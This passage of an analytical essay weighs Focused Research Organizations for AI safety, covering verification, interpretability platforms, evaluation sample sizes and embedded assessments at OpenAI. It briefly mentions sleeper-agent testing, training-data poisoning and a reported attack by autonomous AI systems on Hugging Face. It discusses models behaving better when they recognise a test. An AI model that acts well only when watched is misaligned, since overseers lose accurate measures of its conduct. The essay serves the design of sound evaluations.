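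An engineer could validly prove that the first two bad programs meet their specifications. Even the third specification leaves out how long the program takes. That rarely matters for sorting, but in cryptography an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key by timing a computation. The specification for a bank's payment system would need far more than three conditions, and it is easy to leave one out. Miyazono therefore wants tools that help people check a specification as well as write it.

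Atlas Computing argues that verification favours defenders. An AI system that finds flaws for engineers to fix can also help attackers find the same flaws. With verification, an engineer can write new software and prove it correct without listing the flaws in the old version. This is a real advantage, but Atlas overstates it by saying that one could prove that the software "has no bugs", since a proof rules out only the bugs that the specification covers.

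Atlas has done some early work. Good Ventures' *Atlas Computing* records $100,000 from the donor Open Philanthropy to explore topics in AI safety and write project proposals. In March 2025 Miyazono announced a further grant to prototype tools that turn plain-language descriptions of cryptography into formal specifications. Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono* presumably describes the same project, an AI tool for generating, reviewing and validating specifications. Atlas hired Jason Gross for the ten months of the grant. Gross's experiments suggested that existing AI was good enough to make meaningful progress, and Gross then left to start Theorem Labs. If new ventures can raise money for verification on their own, the FRO's founders will need to say what those ventures would leave undone, which could plausibly be open specifications that the whole field can share.

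The FRO could also build on Lean. Miyazono (2026) reported in *Atlas Computing updates* that an Atlas researcher is technical lead of CSLib, which aims to express all the concepts of undergraduate computer science in Lean. The researcher had also started a project to formalize an Amazon software library for arithmetic with very large numbers.

ARIA is funding a similar deliverable without an FRO. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme divides £59 million among separate teams and is building an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to produce formally verified software. The programme had planned to invest in specialized AI systems that would use the toolkit, and to test the results on systems such as energy grids. General AI models then improved faster than the programme's leaders had projected, so they put more effort into the toolkit and moved the applications towards cybersecurity. Miyazono's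 FRO would have to show what a single team can add to a programme of this size. It would also need milestones that still make sense if AI again improves faster than projected.

### Atlas's founders and Convergent's AI resilience portfolio

Atlas now spends much of its effort on finding people to start new organizations. Atlas Computing's *Incubated Founder*, a 2026 recruitment notice, invites security experts to join a first cohort on protecting AI infrastructure. Possible projects include:

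- stopping thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training;
- stopping saboteurs from tampering with a model, for instance by poisoning its training data;
- proving that a data centre is running existing models, or doing alignment research, and not training a new model.

Atlas Computing gives founders between six months and two years to turn a rough direction into a plan. They then pitch it to donors such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), aiming to launch with an initial grant of around $10 million, about the same as the smallest gift that can anchor a Convergent FRO. Atlas does not guarantee any funding. The projects need not become FROs, and Atlas says it has no preference between nonprofits, startups, think tanks and work inside AI companies.

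Atlas has been a separate nonprofit since 2025, but it is close to Convergent. The recruitment notice lists Convergent as the employer, and Miyazono works at both organizations.

Atlas Computing asks for evidence of demand before anyone builds anything. Founders need experts to confirm that the plan is plausible, and decision-makers to confirm that it would change what they do. *Field Strategist*, Atlas's job description for the staff who scope problems and recruit founders, sets the same requirement. Checking demand first takes little effort and can prevent a team from spending five years on a tool that nobody wants. But expressed interest is much weaker evidence than actual use, because decision-makers risk little by expressing interest in something that does not exist yet.

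Convergent Research is at an earlier stage. It has picked a field but is leaving the choice of projects to a new hire. In a 2026 job advertisement, *AI Partner*, it sought someone to create a portfolio of FROs and other projects in AI resilience, its term for society's capacity to gain from AI while withstanding its risks. The scope includes detecting new pathogens, formal verification, compute governance and "independent evaluation and monitoring capacity". Within six months, the new partner should have written a thesis for the portfolio and helped at least one founding team towards a plan that donors could fund. The advertisement also credits Convergent with over 14 organizations, presumably including some that are not FROs.

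Evaluation and monitoring is the closest any of these plans comes to an FRO for measuring AI models. Miyazono has separately proposed a programme to test models for "sleeper agents", hidden behaviours that a trigger can set off, but the Institute for Progress' *Evan Miyazono* page describes this as led by the US Defense Department. There appears to be no public proposal for an FRO on interpretability tools or evaluation datasets. So far, people have applied the FRO model to AI safety mainly in verification, hardware and security. One likely reason is that engineers in those fields can say in advance what would count as failure, such as the translated library behaving differently from the original or an attacker getting a key out of the enclosure.

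## Interpretability tools and evaluation datasets as deliverables

Interpretability researchers try to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. They mostly study activations, the numbers a model computes between the input and the answer. Users of a commercial chatbot see only the input and the answer. An FRO could therefore build software that lets outside researchers read a model's activations, change them, and see how the answer changes.

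To judge such a project, a donor would need commitments specific enough that the team could fail to meet them. The numbers in this table are only illustrative.

| Measure | Promise that is too easy | Promise that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model coverage | Support 20 open models | Support each of the five most capable open models within 60 days of its release |
| Reproducibility | Publish the code | An outside team reruns 20 published experiments and gets the same result in at least 18 |
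| Outside use | 5,000 registered accounts | 30 papers a year from unconnected groups whose experiments needed the tool |

Coverage needs a deadline because a team could otherwise pick twenty small, old models. Outsiders need to run the reproducibility test because code often depends on something that exists only on its author's machine.

### Existing providers

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) already does much of this. A team at Northeastern University in Boston runs it on a supercomputer in Illinois. A researcher can write an experiment with NDIF's open-source library, NNsight, try it on a small model, and then send the same code to a much larger model that NDIF keeps loaded. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, many researchers can share one loaded model because an experiment may need it for only a fraction of a second.

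The largest model featured in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Few university groups could run it themselves, but Meta released it in 2024, so NDIF does better on size than on recency. NDIF advertises more than 1,000 research citations on the same page and elsewhere lists 32 papers that used its resources. The list of papers is better evidence of use, because researchers can cite a tool without using it.

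NSF announced $9 million for NDIF. HigherGov, which tracks federal awards, records about $6.2 million committed over four years from May 2024. Even $9 million is less than half the smallest standard FRO budget. That makes it hard for an interpretability FRO to pass the university step of Convergent's selection test, since a university already provides the basic service with a handful of engineers. The founders would have to show what NDIF doesn't do, such as supporting new models quickly or serving researchers with no US affiliation or collaborator, who can't use the computers NSF pays for.

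Neuronpedia is a website for exploring features, which are patterns in a model's activations that seem to correspond to concepts. A user can look up a feature for cats, see which texts activate it, and strengthen it to see how the model's answers change. Neuronpedia lists 40 models, nearly all with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and more than five terabytes of data. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba are among the outside groups with releases there, which is good evidence of use because those companies could easily host their own results. Ecosyste.ms counted 794 "stars" for the project on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2026, but this is weaker evidence because starring a project takes only one click.

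Neuronpedia lists donors including Open Philanthropy and Anthropic but not the amounts they gave. Its terms of use, last updated in January 2025, mention no plans to make money. Its founder, Johnny Lin, released the code and four terabytes of data in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), so another group could rebuild much of the site if it closed.

The nonprofit research lab Transluce makes Docent, a tool that helps people analyse how AI agents have behaved. So it would be better to judge Docent by how often outside investigators use it to find real problems they had missed when reading transcripts than by how many models' internals it exposes.

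Startups can also raise private money for interpretability work, so an FRO would have to justify itself by its openness. Goodfire, for example, announced a Series B funding round in February 2026 and later that month described collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model, more than twice the size of NDIF's largest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

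The Federation of American Scientists published the original FRO memo, but its interpretability memo, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, does not propose an FRO. It recommends grants, prizes, tax credits and research agreements between agencies and interpretability groups. It also recommends that federal buyers favour AI systems that people can interpret. Buyers would need to rank systems by interpretability to do this, and the memo acknowledges that such a ranking is hard to define and that standard metrics may be premature.

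A donor can check whether a tool gives access to activations, but not whether an FRO has kept a promise to make models "ten times more interpretable". For new methods, smaller grants look more sensible while nobody can rank the results. In its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in models. A $30 million FRO would cost as much as 30 to 100 of those grants.

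### What an evaluation dataset has to detect

An evaluation dataset is a fixed set of tasks or questions that measures what a model can do or tends to do. It looks like an easier deliverable because anyone can count the items. Suppose an FRO delivers, on time, the 1,000 items it promised for testing whether an AI agent breaks a safety rule. Before releasing a new version of a model, a developer uses them to compare it with the old version. The old version breaks the rule in 10% of cases and the new one in 12%, but the developer doesn't know this yet.

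Say the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good (5% significance). The number of independent items needed for each model is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,800

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two error rates. With 1,000 items, the developer would detect the change only about 30% of the time. The smallest increase that 1,000 items could detect with 80% power is from 10% to roughly 14%. The FRO would have kept its promise and still left the developer unable to answer the question.

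The calculation assumes that each model gets its own set of items. Testing both models on the same items can greatly reduce the number needed. If 8% of the items are too hard for both models, about 1,200 shared items are enough. Near-copies increase the number needed. If 3,800 items come in groups of ten variations on one scenario, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to only about 1,400 independent items. An FRO should therefore promise the smallest difference that its dataset can detect, then calculate how many items that requires.

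A large dataset can still measure the wrong thing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors and restricts its models. Questioning the model cannot measure that, so a valid evaluation might need to include records of how the company responds when a monitor raises an alarm.

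Contamination is a more familiar problem. If test items end up in a model's training data, the model may answer from memory. The usual defence is to keep the items secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the industry group MLCommons runs its AILuminate benchmark privately and holds prompts in reserve so it can rotate them. Google DeepMind staff wrote that, in a related pilot, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts.

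Keeping test items secret conflicts with the first check on an FRO's deliverable, which is whether outsiders can get it. One compromise is to publish the method and a sample of items, and let developers submit models for testing on the rest. But that turns the dataset into a service, which needs staff and new items for as long as people rely on it. The service would then need a long-term home, much as Lean does.

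Tests can also become too easy as models improve. AI went from silver to gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in a single year, so a team that started collecting olympiad-level problems in 2024 could have released a test on which scores had little room to rise. Differences are also harder to measure when scores are near the maximum. By the same formula, it takes about 430 items per model to show that a failure rate has halved from 10% to 5%, but about 4,700 to show a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

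Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), joint work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 12% of real cases but recognizes half of the test items and behaves perfectly on those. The measured failure rate will be 6%, and adding items will only make the wrong figure more precise. An FRO could reduce this error by building items from records of real use and by reporting how often models mention that they are being tested, although that count would miss models that notice without mentioning it.

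### Whether the field lacks ideas more than tools

Good ideas may be the scarcest resource in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and the founders of Resolution come close to saying so. This new nonprofit brings together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a smaller alignment group. Its founders know of no single approach that is highly likely to work, so they plan to pursue many at once and accept that all of them could fail. They set out to raise $100–150 million at first and aim for 40 to 80 staff within two years.

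Research directors at Resolution will have substantial freedom to choose their direction and hire their own teams. This closely resembles one of Convergent's near-misses, in which excellent researchers share a building and follow their own interests. Resolution's founders think the shared building is worth paying for because it lets researchers combine ideas more often. For example, a theory of how neural networks learn might show when to intervene in training, while research on supervising powerful AI might show what behaviour to aim for. Separate organizations that swapped such ideas only every six months would have very few chances to combine them before superintelligence arrived, which the founders think could happen within a few years.

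But Resolution also needs tools. It plans to invest heavily in automating research, says that engineering on this scale is hard for small nonprofits, and hopes to share its automation software with other groups. Its example therefore counts much more against an FRO that promises a breakthrough in understanding AI than against one that gives researchers access to activations. Nobody can schedule a breakthrough, but researchers will need to run experiments on models whichever of several ideas turns out to be right.

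### What happens when the method changes

A team can also build an excellent tool for a method that the field then abandons. An FRO founded in 2024 might well have planned its work around sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small neural networks that split a model's activations into features. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and gave research on them lower priority, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Stanford researchers found that even simple methods did better than SAEs at steering models.

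Researchers have continued to build SAEs all the same. Google DeepMind later released a new collection for its Gemma 3 models, and by January 2026 Neuronpedia offered more than 64 million features from SAEs and a related method across ten of those models. In June, a post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called SAEs a valuable tool and described a new variant.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced another alternative to SAEs. One network describes an activation in ordinary text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The closer the rebuilt version is to the original, the more of the activation's information the text must contain.

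Neuronpedia has coped by adding methods as they appear. According to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, in 2025 it added tools for tracing a model's reasoning steps, and in May 2026 it added natural language autoencoders, while still hosting SAEs. An FRO could do the same by building general software for reading and changing activations, with each method as a replaceable part. The features go out of date faster than the software because each set belongs to a particular model. Researchers have already had to train new SAEs for Gemma 4, for example.

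### Whether five years is too long

A five-year FRO that started in early 2027 would finish in 2032. In Arb Research's table of AI company leaders' stated timelines, the earliest date for fully automated AI research is mid-2027. The Federation of American Scientists' interpretability memo notes a related mismatch, since AI companies project that reliably understanding models' internals could take five to ten years.

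AI agents have also made it much cheaper to write software, which used to be a main reason to hire a large team. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) say that building an interpretability tool or starting a research project often takes "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt", but that the results are hard to find and poorly organized. This is a good argument for a shared platform, though not necessarily one with thirty employees.

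Even when code is cheap, someone still has to pay for the computers that hold large models, check that a tool's output is correct, and help outsiders use it. But cheap code removes much of the case for an FRO that would spend most of its budget on programmers. Founders with a stronger case should probably still plan for a smaller team, a usable release in the first year, and a decision within about 18 months on whether to continue.

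### Whether outsiders can study the models that matter

The companies with the most capable models rarely let outsiders look inside. OpenAI allowed slightly more access in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and the evaluation group METR would work inside the company.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the raw text in which the models reason before answering. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but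 a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The terms also fall short of GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

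For an FRO, the limits on publication are a bigger problem than the lack of Slack. Outsiders can't rerun an experiment on a model they can't access, so work on the models people most want to understand would fail the reproducibility test. A partial solution is to develop tools on open models and then use them inside the companies. Transluce may use some of its own tools at OpenAI, and Goodfire will analyse model internals there with its own platform, though mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

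An FRO could promise a tool that a developer can install on its own machines and use without sending any data out. The FRO could deliver this without special access from anyone, and outsiders could test the tool on open models. Companies would still decide whether to use it and whether to let anyone publish the results.

### Whether shared tools speed up AI itself

Tools for studying AI can also help people build it. Lean has already sped up AI for mathematics, and interpretability could speed up AI development too. Goodfire's work at OpenAI covers debugging training runs as well as alignment, and a developer who can see why a training run went wrong may be able to build a stronger model. Developers can also train models to do well on a public set of difficult test tasks.

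Convergent Research consults experts on specific risks and has refused three or four proposals, which suggests that its review has some effect. It doesn't name the proposals, so it is hard to tell what it considers too risky. The review also takes place before launch, when nobody knows who the main users will be. Resolution plans to check its work for possible misuse before publishing, and an FRO could do the same with each major release.

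The risk depends on what the FRO builds. Software for inspecting open models probably adds little, since NNsight is already public and AI companies can inspect their own models. A method that found and fixed the causes of failed training runs would add more, and an FRO might reasonably share it only with safety researchers at first.
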